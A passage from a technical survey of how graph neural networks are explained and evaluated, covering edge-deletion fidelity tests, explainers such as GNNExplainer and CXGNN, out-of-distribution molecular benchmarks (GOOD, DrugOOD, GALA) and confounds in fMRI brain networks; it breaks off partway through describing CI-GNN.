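In real recordings, nobody knows the true graph. *Joint Discovery of Graph Structure and Dynamics in Stochastic Interacting Particle Systems* (2026) reports accurate recovery on simulated trajectories, which improved with more data and was robust to noise. It also applies the method to recordings from electrodes inside the brain during epileptic seizures, where the fitted dynamics stayed stable under different modelling choices and predicted the next time step well. But in the particle simulations, a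 model with a fifth of its edges wrong predicted the next step almost as well as one with the true graph, so the seizure results provide little evidence about whether the inferred links between brain regions are real.

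## Deleting edges to see what a trained model relies on

Edge-recovery scores measure how well a model's edge weights match the true graph, but the prediction may not depend on an edge with a large weight. A more direct check is to delete edges from a trained network's input and measure how much the prediction changes. This intervenes on the model's input and leaves the system that produced the data unchanged.

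Suppose a network labels graphs by whether they contain a house motif, and most houses in its training data stood on trees. One test graph has six house edges, six tree edges and one edge connecting the two parts. A researcher deletes edges and runs the network again, with these (invented) results:

| Edges in the input | Probability of "house" |
|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.95 |
| House edges deleted | 0.94 |
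| Tree edges deleted | 0.30 |

The house determines the label, but the prediction depends on the tree.

An explanation, in this literature, is a subgraph that supposedly accounts for a prediction. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, call it sufficient if the prediction holds when the rest of the graph changes, and necessary if changing the explanation changes the prediction. It is faithful if it is both. Two common scores are

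Fid− = | p(whole graph) − p(explanation alone) |

Fid+ = | p(whole graph) − p(graph without the explanation) |

where p is the probability of the original prediction. A faithful explanation has a low Fid− and a high Fid+. Leaving the connecting edge in place, the house scores 0.65 and 0.01, and the tree scores 0.01 and 0.65. The tree is the faithful explanation, however unwelcome it may be to the person who trained the network.

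### Four ways to find the edges

The researcher above already suspected the tree. Without a suspect, somebody has to search, and even 13 edges have 8,192 subsets.

GNNExplainer, by Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), replaces the search with gradient descent. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that scales the messages along it, then adjusts these numbers to minimise

−log p(original prediction | masked graph) + a penalty on the size of the mask

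GNNExplainer keeps the network's weights fixed, whereas DisC learns its edge masks while training the network. In the example, keeping the house edges barely raises the probability, so the penalty pushes their mask values towards 0 and the tree remains. On synthetic graphs with planted motifs, GNNExplainer beat the alternatives by up to 43.0% in explanation accuracy.

GNNExplainer can leave out edges that matter. For a network whose score is a sum of contributions from neighbours, *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) proves that the best subgraph under GNNExplainer's objective contains exactly the edges with positive contributions. If three neighbours contribute +3, +1 and −2, that subgraph leaves out the third edge, although deleting it from the full graph would raise the score from 2 to 4.

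CF-GNNExplainer searches for the smallest set of deletions that changes the predicted class. Its loss has one term that stays active until the class flips and another that grows with the number of deleted edges. If either of two forks in the tree is enough to trigger "house", GNNExplainer can return just one, while CF-GNNExplainer has to break both. The paper that introduced CF-GNNExplainer reports an accuracy of at least 94% for its explanations.

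RC-Explainer starts with no edges and adds them one at a time. A second network, trained with reinforcement learning, chooses each edge. Its reward reflects how much the new edge changes the prediction, given the edges already chosen. The reward therefore depends on the order in which edges are added. When a graph has two forks and either is enough for the prediction, adding the edges of the second fork brings almost no reward once the first is in place.

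CXGNN, by Behnam and Wang (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, works differently:

1. It treats each node and its neighbourhood as a small causal model, in which the neighbours affect the node and every node and edge has a hidden noise variable.
2. It fits small neural networks that turn the noise into a probability for the node's label, computed by averaging the effects of interventions on the neighbours.
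3. It scores each node by the sum of y × p(y) over its possible labels y, and returns the neighbourhood of the highest-scoring node.

Behnam and Wang compared the explainers on six kinds of synthetic graph. CXGNN returned exactly the planted motif in 44% to 100% of graphs, depending on the kind, while GNNExplainer did so in at most 2.2%. RC-Explainer found every node of the motif on five of the six kinds, but usually included extra nodes. It matched the motif exactly in all graphs of one kind, half the graphs of another, and none of the graphs of the other four.

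This comparison does not show that CXGNN explains a network better. In these data a node's label is 1 if it belongs to the motif and 0 otherwise, so the score in step 3 is the fitted probability that the node is in the motif. The labels used in fitting already identify the motif nodes. The published algorithm also never runs the network it is meant to explain. On the example graph, CXGNN should return the house, although the network relies on the tree.

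Behnam and Wang would probably accept that description, since they motivate CXGNN with this case and want to find the subgraph that causes the label. Their goal is reasonable, but it concerns the data, whereas a researcher auditing a network needs to know what the network uses.

CXGNN's exact matches were much rarer on real molecules. Behnam and Wang then counted any explanation that lay inside the known chemical group and covered at least 60% of it. By this measure, CXGNN scored 67% for benzene rings and 75% for a fluoride–carbonyl combination. RC-Explainer found only 0.2% of the ring atoms on benzene, compared with 100% of the motif on most synthetic graphs. A drop this large may come from the settings used to run RC-Explainer.

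### Graphs unlike any in training

Deleting the six tree edges leaves most of the tree's nodes isolated. If no training graph had isolated nodes, the fall from 0.95 to 0.30 might be how the network responds to any broken graph. The networks that Gao and colleagues trained without shortcuts also lost accuracy when unfamiliar pieces appeared at test time. GNNExplainer has a similar problem, because a mask of 0.4 on an edge creates a graph with a fractional edge.

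A simple control is to delete six edges at random from the same graph. If that also gives 0.30, the original drop is not evidence about the tree. Researchers have proposed several fixes that are more systematic.

RFid− and RFid+ are versions of the two fidelity scores that repeatedly delete random subsets of edges, so each altered graph stays closer to the original. But Azzolin and colleagues prove that RFid+ does not account for useless edges in an explanation. If only one edge in an explanation matters and each edge is deleted with probability 0.3, the chance of losing the important edge is the same whether the explanation has two edges or two hundred. They propose deleting a fixed number of edges instead. With one deletion, an explanation of two edges loses the important one half the time, and an explanation of ten edges loses it a tenth of the time. For a self-explaining GNN called GSAT,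 enlarging the explanation from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% moved RFid+ from 18 to 21, while their measure fell from 54 to 34.

Another fix is to replace the rest of the graph with the corresponding part of a different graph. Replacing the tree attached to the house with a wheel from another example gives a graph that the data generator could have produced, so a changed prediction is better evidence that the model relied on the tree. This works well for synthetic graphs, but splicing two molecules together can produce an impossible molecule.

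The choice between these tests can affect which model scores best. In one comparison by Azzolin and colleagues, LECI scored 81 for sufficiency and GSAT 78 when the test included swapped parts, but GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82 with random deletions alone. These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs, so the reversal could be chance. Azzolin and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that two measures of this family can disagree as much as their scale allows.

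*GInX-Eval* avoids testing a network on unfamiliar graphs by retraining it. The researcher removes the edges that an explainer ranks highest, retrains the network on the reduced graphs, and measures how much accuracy it loses. But in the example, a network retrained without trees could learn to recognise houses and do just as well, so the trees would seem unimportant even though the original network relied on them. Retraining a gene model without its graph has the same problem because it measures what the graph adds to training rather than what a particular trained model uses.

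### Networks that never used the motif

Many evaluations compare the explanation with a known answer instead of deleting edges. Tortorella (2025) describes this as the typical procedure, which starts from data sets with ground-truth explanations. The 43.0% for GNNExplainer and the exact matches for CXGNN come from this kind of comparison.

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) argues that the network may not use the planted answer. In the example, an explainer that correctly returns the tree would score zero, while one that wrongly returns the house would get a perfect score. The score therefore does not distinguish explainer errors from shortcuts in the network.

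Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found that a network can classify the graphs in some standard benchmarks without detecting the structures that define the classes. In one benchmark, BA2Motif, half the graphs contain a house-shaped subgraph and the other half contain a five-node cycle. The house has six edges and the cycle has five, so the average number of neighbours per node is 2.08 in every house graph and 2 in every cycle graph. A network can classify all the graphs perfectly from that average alone, without detecting either shape. Two of the other three benchmarks they tested have the same flaw.

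All three trained architectures reached 100% accuracy, and their explanations were scored by ROC AUC. CAM is an explainer that reads off each node's contribution to the output. On BA2Motif, its explanations for a recursive network called GESN scored 0.77 against the planted house and 1.0 against the nodes with the most neighbours, so GESN had apparently learned to count edges.

Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that the other two architectures learned the planted rule instead. Their results fit this less well for one of them, GC, whose CAM explanations on BA2Motif scored 0.84 against the house and 0.97 against the well-connected nodes. Adding one edge to every cycle graph and rerunning the trained networks would help settle the question, because a network that counts edges should then misclassify the cycle graphs as house graphs.

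In the same study, GNNExplainer mostly scored closer to random explanations than to the other two explainers, and Fontanesi and colleagues set its results aside as unreliable.

A better benchmark would give the network only one way to reach the right answer. The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* includes a task called infection, in which a node's label is its distance from an infected node, so a network has to use the edges along the path to get the distances right. With real data, the network may have other ways to do so. Behnam and Wang cite a finding that 32% of the non-mutagenic molecules in MUTAG, a common benchmark, contain one of the two chemical groups that researchers treat as the correct explanation for mutagenicity.

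### Networks that supply their own explanations

A perfectly faithful explanation of an ordinary GNN's prediction may be useless. Azzolin and colleagues consider injective networks, which give different neighbourhoods different representations. Any change within such a network's receptive field alters its output at least slightly, so the only perfectly faithful explanation of a graph's label is the whole graph.

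In principle, self-explaining GNNs such as DIR and CIGA avoid this by construction, because the classifier makes its prediction from only the subgraph that a separate detector has selected. Yet Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, found shortcomings in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness. According to Azzolin and colleagues (2025), their results suggest that the classifiers are more faithful to random subgraphs than to the networks' own explanations.

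The cause is leakage. The detector passes messages over the whole graph before it scores the edges, so its representation of a house node already contains information about the tree. If the classifier takes those representations as input, deleting the tree changes the prediction even though the tree is not in the explanation. Information also leaks when the detector gives unwanted edges a small weight instead of zero, or when the final readout averages over all nodes.

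Closing the leaks helped in some cases. On graphs made from coloured digits, three such changes raised LECI's accuracy from 26% to 75% and its faithfulness from 48 to 61. On a set of molecules, the same changes lowered accuracy from 71% to 59% and faithfulness from 43 to 21. Azzolin and colleagues suspect that the labels of those molecules can't be predicted from a small part of each molecule. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) adds a linear classifier that handles rules about node features, leaving the GNN to find motifs. This improved faithfulness almost tenfold in some settings where the label depended on both features and motifs, but made no clear difference when it depended on a motif alone.

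Even without a leak of this kind, a network's explanation can fail to show what the network uses. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the label depends on whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node. The detector counts the red and blue nodes, then returns the green node if red is at least as common and the violet node otherwise. The classifier predicts the label from the colour of the node it receives. The network is always right, but its explanation is always a node that has nothing to do with the label.

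Researchers have proved that five self-explaining designs, including CAL, can reach the lowest possible error while giving false explanations. They also deliberately trained networks to do this. On the MUTAG dataset, GSAT lost only one point of accuracy (from 80.6% to 79.6%) while giving the false explanations they had chosen.

Standard measures often miss the deception. Take a graph with six red nodes and four blue ones, for which the explanation is the green node. If a researcher keeps only that node, there are no red or blue nodes left, the detector still returns green, and the prediction stays the same. Deleting edges also changes nothing, because the colour counts do not depend on edges. The test that Azzolin and colleagues propose, EST, keeps the explanation and tries many combinations of the other nodes and edges:

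EST = the largest change in prediction over all graphs between the explanation and the full graph

One such combination contains the green and violet nodes and the four blue ones. Blue is now more common, so the detector returns violet and the prediction flips, which shows that the explanation is insufficient.

With up to 50 altered graphs per example, EST rejected 94% to 97% of the false explanations on MUTAG, where Fid+ rejected about 5%. On the coloured-node task, EST rejected about half. EST will sometimes reject a faithful explanation, because an altered graph may change the prediction merely by being unfamiliar. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider trusting a false explanation worse.

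The problem also arises in ordinary training. On digit graphs, SMGNN reached 86.8% accuracy, but its explanations highlighted the background, and EST rejected 99.5% of them. GSAT reached 94.7% on the same graphs. Its explanations correctly picked out the digits, and EST rejected 2.4% of them. On a set of sentences, GSAT returned each whole sentence as its explanation, and EST rejected none. The whole input is always sufficient, so EST cannot detect an explanation that includes too much.

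### Finding the right subgraph is not enough

These results matter for networks designed to ignore shortcuts, which researchers often evaluate by how well the extracted subgraph matches the true cause. A detector might always return exactly the house, but if the house nodes' representations still contain information about the tree, attaching the house to a wheel instead can change the predicted label. Azzolin and colleagues prove that even a perfect detector does not make predictions stable across environments unless the subgraph is also strictly sufficient.

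They also prove a limit on how much the average probability of the correct label can differ between familiar and unfamiliar data. The limit grows with errors in the extracted subgraph and with the influence of everything outside it. In experiments with three models on three data sets, models with better combined scores for subgraph quality and faithfulness had smaller differences (a correlation of −0.83). Nine results are too few to separate the effects of quality and faithfulness, but the proof gives a reason to expect both to matter.

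### Edges in the model and edges in the world

Deleting the false X–Y edge from the three-gene network changes its prediction for Y. The test correctly shows that the network relies on the edge, even though gene X has no effect on gene Y. The test can also miss a real effect. If a network predicts tomorrow's Y almost entirely from today's Y, deleting the correct edge Z→Y will barely change its prediction.

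GNNExplainer highlighted nitro groups (NO₂) in the molecules that Ying and colleagues studied. If the network's prediction drops when a researcher deletes such a group from the input, the network uses it. Testing whether the group makes a molecule mutagenic requires laboratory comparisons of molecules with and without it. Deleting the group's bonds from a graph does not produce a representation of a real alternative molecule.

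Mesinovic and colleagues warn of "causal-washing", the use of causal terms without supporting evidence, and propose separating causally inspired architectures from causally validated discoveries. By that distinction, all four explainers are causally inspired. CXGNN intervenes inside a model fitted to labels, and it assumes from the start that neighbouring nodes affect one another.

Deletion tests can still weaken a claim about the world. If a researcher cites a network's accuracy as evidence that two genes interact, but deleting the edge between them in several ways leaves the predictions unchanged, the accuracy does not support that claim.

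## Molecules from unseen scaffolds and assays

Drug researchers mostly want predictions for untested molecules, which often differ from those in the training data. A network that relies on a shortcut should do worse on unfamiliar molecules, so many researchers treat accuracy on them as a sign of causal learning. But accuracy can also fall or hold up for other reasons.

### How a core structure or a laboratory test becomes a shortcut

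A molecule's scaffold is its core, made up of its rings and the chains that link them. When chemists find an active molecule, they usually make many variants with the same scaffold and different side groups. In the resulting dataset, most molecules with one scaffold may be active and most with another inactive. A network can then score well by recognising scaffolds, without learning which side groups matter. Splitting the molecules randomly into training and test sets won't reveal this, because variants of the same scaffold end up in both.

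A molecule's size can also predict activity without causing it if chemists enlarge promising molecules step by step, so that the larger ones in a collection tend to be active. An assay is a laboratory test of a set of molecules, such as a test for binding to a particular protein. Assays differ in the molecules they test and the protocols they follow, so a pattern that identifies active molecules in one assay may be useless in another.

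A molecule's scaffold can be part of the cause of its label, rather than a shortcut, if it holds side groups in the right position or binds to the protein itself. In *GOOD*, a benchmark of graph data under changed conditions, Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) assume that scaffold and size "should not determine the label", but they acknowledge that causal and irrelevant features may be hard to separate in practice.

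### How GOOD and DrugOOD hold molecules out

GOOD has 11 data sets, three of them molecular. One of these, GOOD-HIV, asks whether a molecule stops HIV from replicating. Gui and colleagues divide the molecules in two ways:

- In a covariate split, they sort the molecules by scaffold or size, and no scaffold or size group appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.
- In a concept split, the same scaffolds or sizes appear throughout, but their link with the label changes. If most large molecules in the training set are active, most of those in the test set may be inactive.

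A covariate split therefore tests a network on unfamiliar structures, while a concept split tests it on misleading ones. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) objects that a pure shift of either kind is only possible with synthetic graphs or added synthetic features. With real molecules, Gui and colleagues can only choose which molecules to include, and they acknowledge that creating a concept shift this way also changes the mix of structures.

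*DrugOOD* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from ChEMBL, a public database of measured drug activity. It ranks the scaffolds, sizes or assays and splits the ranking so that about 60% of the molecules are for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. It ranks assays by the number of molecules tested, because an assay of 5,000 molecules is usually a different type of experiment from an assay of ten.

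One weakness of the assay split as a test of causal learning is that, in the version most graph researchers use, the network's input includes the molecule but not the protein. Different assays often involve different proteins, and a molecule that binds to one may not bind to another. No part of the molecule determines the label in every assay, so some loss of accuracy on unseen assays is unavoidable.

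### Ordinary training against methods built for shifts

Both benchmarks score these tasks by ROC AUC, which here measures how well a model ranks active molecules above inactive ones. On the least noisy DrugOOD data, models trained the ordinary way scored 89.6% on familiar assays and 72.0% on unseen ones. Scores fell from 87.2% to 69.5% on unseen scaffolds and from 92.4% to 67.5% on unseen molecule sizes. These drops are much larger than the variation between runs, since the standard deviation over three runs was about 0.5 points or less on the unseen data.

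Several methods use environment labels to prevent such drops. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for a representation for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. VREx penalises differences in error between environments, and GroupDRO minimises the error in the worst one. On GOOD-HIV with unseen scaffolds, ordinary training scored 69.6%, and the seven alternatives ranged from 67.5% (DIR) to 70.8% (VREx). With unseen sizes, ordinary training scored 59.9%, and the alternatives ranged from 57.1% to 60.1%.

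DrugOOD gave a similar result. On all nine test sets, ordinary training beat IRM, GroupDRO and two methods that make representations similar across environments. The column headings for these scores contradict another table in the paper, but the ranking is the same however the columns are labeled. Mixup, which trains on blends of examples, beat ordinary training on three of the nine, by at most 0.25 points.

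On GOOD-HIV with a concept shift in size, DIR scored 72.6% against 63.3% for ordinary training, but it scored lower on familiar data, 79.2% against 88.1%. A network that had stopped using size as a shortcut would show this pattern. However, DIR beat ordinary training on only three of GOOD's twelve shifted molecular tests, and all three were concept shifts. On unseen scaffolds in a solubility task, its error was three times that of ordinary training.

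### The validation set can decide the ranking

Researchers train many versions of a network, with different settings and stopping points, and keep the one that does best on a validation set. Suppose the causal part of a molecule matches the label in 75% of cases everywhere, while the scaffold matches it in 90% of the training data. On a validation set drawn from the same source, a network that follows the scaffold scores 90% and one that follows the causal part scores 75%, so researchers keep the first. With a different validation set, they would keep the second only if the scaffold matched the label in less than 75% of cases.

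The choice of validation data can change scores more than the choice of method. On GOOD-HIV with a concept shift in size, ordinary training scored 44.8% when Gui and colleagues chose the stopping point with familiar validation data, and 63.3% when they chose it with shifted validation data. This 18.5-point gain is about twice DIR's lead over ordinary training on that test. A score below 50% means that the network tended to rank inactive molecules above active ones, as one would expect if it had learned a link with size that later reversed. On unseen scaffolds in the solubility task, however, familiar validation data led to a lower error than shifted validation data.

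Using shifted validation data is legitimate if a laboratory has results from several assays and keeps the test assays separate. But those data contain information about how conditions vary, which matters when a method is claimed to work without it. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that, on non-graph data, choosing models by a measure of conditional independence worked better than choosing by validation accuracy.

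### Why a network cannot infer the environments by itself

Environment labels are often expensive to collect, so several methods try to do without them. DIR creates artificial environments by swapping parts between graphs, and others, such as MoleOOD, infer the environments from the pooled data. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove that neither approach can work without further assumptions.

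Creating artificial environments can make the problem worse. Suppose the side group causes the label and matches it in 75% of molecules, while the scaffold matches it in 85%, and the network has mistaken the scaffold for the cause. If we swap in side groups from other molecules and keep each label, the scaffold still matches the label in 85% of molecules, but the side group now matches it in only 50%, so the artificial data contain no evidence for the true cause.

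Inferring environments fails for a different reason. Imagine two laboratories that contribute equal numbers of molecules. In case A the side group is the cause, and in case B the scaffold is. The table gives the share of molecules in which each part matches the label:

| | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: side group (cause) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Case A: scaffold | 90% | 70% | 80% |
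| Case B: side group | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Case B: scaffold (cause) | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Someone who knows which laboratory each molecule came from can identify the cause, because it matches the label at the same rate in every laboratory. In the pooled data, both parts match the label in 64% of molecules, only the side group in 16%, only the scaffold in 16% and neither in 4%. These percentages are the same in both cases, so any algorithm given only the pooled data must give the same answer for both and be wrong in one. The argument has the same form as the one about worlds 1 and 2, but here the shortcut has many exceptions.

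Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions to restore identification. Variation sufficiency requires the shortcut's link with the label to differ between at least two training environments. Variation consistency requires the same part to be the stronger predictor in every environment. The cases above violate variation consistency. In case A, the scaffold is the stronger predictor in one laboratory and the weaker in the other.

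These two assumptions do not seem to be enough. Suppose the side group is the cause and matches the label in 80% of molecules in both laboratories, while the scaffold matches it in 75% and 65%. Or suppose the scaffold is the cause and matches the label in 70% in both, while the side group matches it in 85% and 75%. Both assumptions hold in both cases, and the side group is always the stronger predictor. Yet the pooled data are again identical, with 80% for the side group and 70% for the scaffold. An algorithm would also need to be told whether the cause is the stronger or the weaker predictor.

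### GALA

CIGA assumes that the cause is the more consistent part of graphs with the same label, and DisC that the shortcut is easier to learn. Chen and colleagues designed GALA to handle both situations:

1. Train an ordinary network, called the assistant, which tends to learn whichever pattern is strongest.
2. Divide the training graphs into those the assistant labels correctly and those it labels wrongly.
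3. Train a second network to extract the part that graphs with the same label have in common across the two groups.

If most house motifs in the training graphs are attached to trees and the network has learned to predict the label from the trees, it labels a house on a tree correctly and a house on a wheel incorrectly. The two graphs share only the house.

The proof that GALA finds the cause also requires, roughly, that splitting the graphs by whether the assistant predicts their labels correctly separates them by shortcut. This holds if the assistant has learned the shortcut. If it has learned the cause instead, the graphs it gets wrong are those in which the cause does not match the label, and the reasoning in step 3 would favour the shortcut. Chen and colleagues argue that in this situation the assistant learns some of both the cause and the shortcut, so the method still works.

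The paper's synthetic experiments support these claims. On three-class graphs, when the causal part matched the label in 80% of cases and the shortcut matched it in 60%, GALA scored 84.3%, CIGA 84.0% and ordinary training 77.3%. When the causal part matched the label in 70% of cases and the shortcut in 90%, GALA scored 72.5%, CIGA 43.6% and ordinary training 42.7%.

The validation graphs may have supplied the information that is missing according to the theory. Chen and colleagues weakened the shortcut by 20 points in the validation set, so in the harder task it matched the label no more often than the cause did. They used this set to choose GALA's settings from options that included seven penalty strengths, two types of assistant and two ways of grouping graphs. The other methods used the same validation set, but most had fewer options.

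Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on six DrugOOD splits. EC50 and Ki are two measures of how strongly a molecule acts. The table gives the ROC AUC in per cent, with the standard deviation over five random seeds:

| Method | EC50, assay | EC50, scaffold | EC50, size | Ki, assay | Ki, scaffold | Ki, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.4 ± 1.6 | 64.6 ± 1.3 | 61.6 ± 1.5 | 74.6 ± 2.3 | 69.4 ± 1.7 | 76.6 ± 1.3 |
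| CAL | 75.1 ± 2.7 | 64.8 ± 1.6 | 63.4 ± 0.9 | 75.2 ± 1.7 | 71.1 ± 4.8 | 72.9 ± 1.7 |
| CIGA | 75.0 ± 2.5 | 65.4 ± 1.2 | 64.1 ± 1.1 | 74.0 ± 2.5 | 71.9 ± 3.3 | 74.5 ± 2.3 |
| DisC | 61.9 ± 7.8 | 54.1 ± 5.7 | 57.6 ± 1.6 | 54.1 ± 8.5 | 55.4 ± 10.5 | 50.8 ± 9.3 |
| GALA | 77.6 ± 2.9 | 66.3 ± 0.5 | 64.3 ± 1.2 | 77.9 ± 2.5 | 73.2 ± 0.9 | 77.4 ± 2.0 |
| Upper reference | 84.8 ± 0.6 | 82.7 ± 1.2 | 84.5 ± 0.6 | 91.1 ± 1.4 | 88.6 ± 0.6 | 92.5 ± 0.5 |

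On average over the six splits, ordinary training scored 70.5%, CAL 70.4%, CIGA 70.8% and GALA 72.8%. GALA closed about an eighth of the gap between ordinary training and the upper reference (87.4%). On two splits, GALA led ordinary training by about one point, which was less than the variation between seeds. DisC, which did well on coloured digits, was close to chance on several splits.

IRM and VREx also finished within half a point of ordinary training, but this was an unfair test. Chen and colleagues used two random halves of the training data in place of real environments. Random halves follow the same distribution, so these methods had no differences between environments to learn from. The results in GOOD and DrugOOD, where these methods had real environments, are better evidence that they add little.

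These molecular scores date from 2023, and newer methods may do better. GOOD is still in use, and *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) calls it the most comprehensive and authoritative benchmark of its kind. Gao and colleagues found similar results in their 2026 comparison on synthetic molecules.

### A benchmark that favoured the causal models

*Causal integration in graph neural networks toward enhanced classification* (Job, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. According to its abstract, causality-enhanced GNNs "consistently outperform" their traditional counterparts in graph classification. The study compared nine models, including CAL versions of three standard GNNs (GCN, GAT and GIN), on seven data sets: three of molecules and proteins, two citation networks and two social networks.

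The paper's accuracy table does not support this. The CAL version beat the plain version in 7 of 15 comparisons on the five graph-classification data sets, and in 9 of 21 with the two citation networks included. Its largest win was 1.2 points, and its largest loss was 13.3 points, on a set of only 188 molecules. Job and colleagues trained every model for 20 epochs, whereas CAL's developers used 100, which may have held CAL back.

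Job and colleagues also rely on F-scores, which combine precision and recall, but some of these are hard to reconcile with the accuracies. For example, on a Reddit data set with 11 classes, the GNN GraphSAGE had an accuracy of 34% and an F-score of 0.92.

Job and colleagues tested CAL using five-fold cross-validation with random splits, with no unseen scaffolds or assays, no interventions and no known causal subgraphs. A model can do as well on such splits by learning shortcuts as by learning causes, so even a clear win for CAL would have shown only associational accuracy, and a loss would not have shown that it failed to find causes. Job and colleagues conclude that attention alone is not enough for accurate causal inference, and suggest that later work should measure how stable predictions are under counterfactual changes.

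### Causal features on sixteen prediction tasks

Testing on shifted data is better than testing on a random split, but it may still not reward causal learning. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) examined this on 16 prediction tasks covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The tasks used tables instead of graphs, and each table was divided into domains, such as groups of patients, so a model could be trained on some domains and tested on others.

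Nastl and Hardt used published research to classify the columns of each table. In the diabetes task, they classed education and former smoking as causal. They classed obesity as arguably causal, because diabetes treatment can also raise weight, and high blood pressure as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes causes it. They trained many kinds of model on each set of columns.

On all 16 tasks, models trained on every column were the most accurate in both familiar and new domains, within error bars. On 7 of the tasks, models limited to the causal columns did little more than predict the most common label. Their accuracy fell at least as much in a new domain as that of models with every column, except on one task, where they just predicted the most common label. On the five tasks with anti-causal columns, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. Special methods such as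 IRM did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal columns.

Nastl and Hardt may have misclassified some columns, so they repeated the tests with single columns added or removed and with 500 random subsets per task. The only exceptions came from predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, where removing the skill being tested improved accuracy in new domains, although that skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

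These results do not contradict causal theory, which promises something narrower. If the data include every direct cause of the outcome, and the way those causes produce it stays the same, the causal model minimises

the largest average error over all possible interventions on the features

A model with the smallest worst-case error can still do worse in a typical case. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, illustrate this with simulated data of the form

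y = ax + s·br + noise

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones (though the equation treats both alike), and s is 1 in training but can change in the test. Take a = b = 1, a single r, and let x, r and the noise be independent with variance 1. A model that uses only x has an average squared error of 1 + s², and a model that uses both has an error of 1 + (1 − s)². With s still at 1, the errors are 2 for the causal model and 1 for the full one. At s = −1 they are 2 and 5. The full model wins as long as the non-causal relation keeps more than half its original strength.

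Machlanski and colleagues looked at three of the tasks with the largest gaps and found that the non-causal columns had hardly shifted. Some columns that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, such as place of birth in the income task, had shifted most. Machlanski and colleagues suggest that these columns were misclassified or that unmeasured confounders affected them. Nastl and Hardt raise another possibility, that real effects vary from place to place. For example, smaller classes may improve teaching results much more in Tennessee than in California.

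Accuracy under shift can also overstate or understate how much causal structure a network has learned about molecules. If chemists everywhere enlarge their promising molecules, a network that relies on size will score well on every held-out assay. A network that has correctly learned which side group binds to one protein may fail on an assay of a different protein.

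## Diagnosis from brain scans and blood samples

Nobody knows the true graph that connects brain regions, or genes measured in blood, to a psychiatric diagnosis, and researchers can rarely change one of its edges in a living person. Chemists, by contrast, know a molecule's bonds and can make a variant to test whether a side group matters. Psychiatric researchers instead mostly check whether a graph neural network stays accurate on data from a hospital not included in its training, and whether the connections it highlights agree with earlier medical findings.

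### How correlated signals become a brain network

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen levels, which change with neural activity. Researchers scan a person at rest for several minutes, average the signal within each brain region and correlate the regions' signals. *CI-GNN* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2023) divides the brain into 116 regions and connects a fifth of the 6,670 pairs in each person's graph, giving 1,334 edges.

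Breathing alone can produce such an edge. A deep breath lowers the carbon dioxide in the blood, which reduces blood flow to the brain and therefore the fMRI signal. Lynch, Silver and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalent and sex-biased breathing patterns modify functional connectivity MRI in young adults*, examined 440 hours of scans from 440 healthy people. After a deep breath, the signal fell across the whole brain and recovered about 30 seconds later. Traces of this pattern remained after standard data cleaning.

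Suppose two brain regions have independent activity, each with variance 1, and breathing adds the same fluctuation, with variance 0.5, to both signals. The signals then correlate at 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.33. Breathing is a common cause, like gene Z, and the edge between the regions is false, like the X–Y edge.

Head movement distorts the graph by weakening correlations between distant regions and strengthening those between close ones (Kay, Montez and colleagues, 2025, *Motion impact score for detecting spurious brain-behavior associations*). Autistic participants move more on average, and some early researchers attributed weaker long-distance connections to autism when movement explained the result. In scans of 9,652 children, standard cleaning reduced the share of signal variance linked to movement from 73% to 23%.

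Kay and colleagues then tested 45 traits, such as body mass index, in 7,270 of the children. After standard cleaning, movement still significantly exaggerated the association between trait and connectivity for 42% of traits and masked it for 38%. Discarding the moments with the most movement cut the share of exaggerated associations to 2% but did not lower the share of masked ones. Discarding data can also exclude the most restless participants, who may be the ones with the trait under study. Because patients with a given condition may move more in every hospital, holding out one hospital would not expose the effect of movement.

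Scans from different hospitals differ partly because of the scanners used. *Assessing Multi-Site rs-fMRI-Based Connectomic Harmonization Using Information Theory* describes a model in which a measured connection is the sum of an average, a scanner effect, an effect of whom the site recruits, a disorder effect, an individual effect and noise. The scanner and recruitment effects are hard to separate in ordinary studies, because each site has its own scanner and participants, but they can be separated by scanning the same people at every site. *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* reports doing this with nine people, 12 sites and 411 sessions. It also notes that ABIDE, the autism collection that Zheng and colleagues used, came from 17 sites with no unified protocol.

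A network that identified the scanner could exploit differences between sites in the proportion of patients. This would gain little in the data of Zheng and colleagues, where guessing the more common group at each site would be right for 55% of the autism participants and 54% of the depression participants.

### How CI-GNN separates a subgraph

Zheng and colleagues designed CI-GNN to find the part of a person's brain graph that is causally related to the diagnosis. It works in three steps:

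1. A GNN encodes each region as 64 numbers, of which 56 form the "causal" part α and eight form the remainder β. A decoder has to rebuild the original graph from both parts, so that together they keep its information.
2. Training also minimises I(α; β) − I(α; Y | β), where Y is the diagnosis. The first term pushes the two parts to be independent. The second rewards α for carrying information about the diagnosis.
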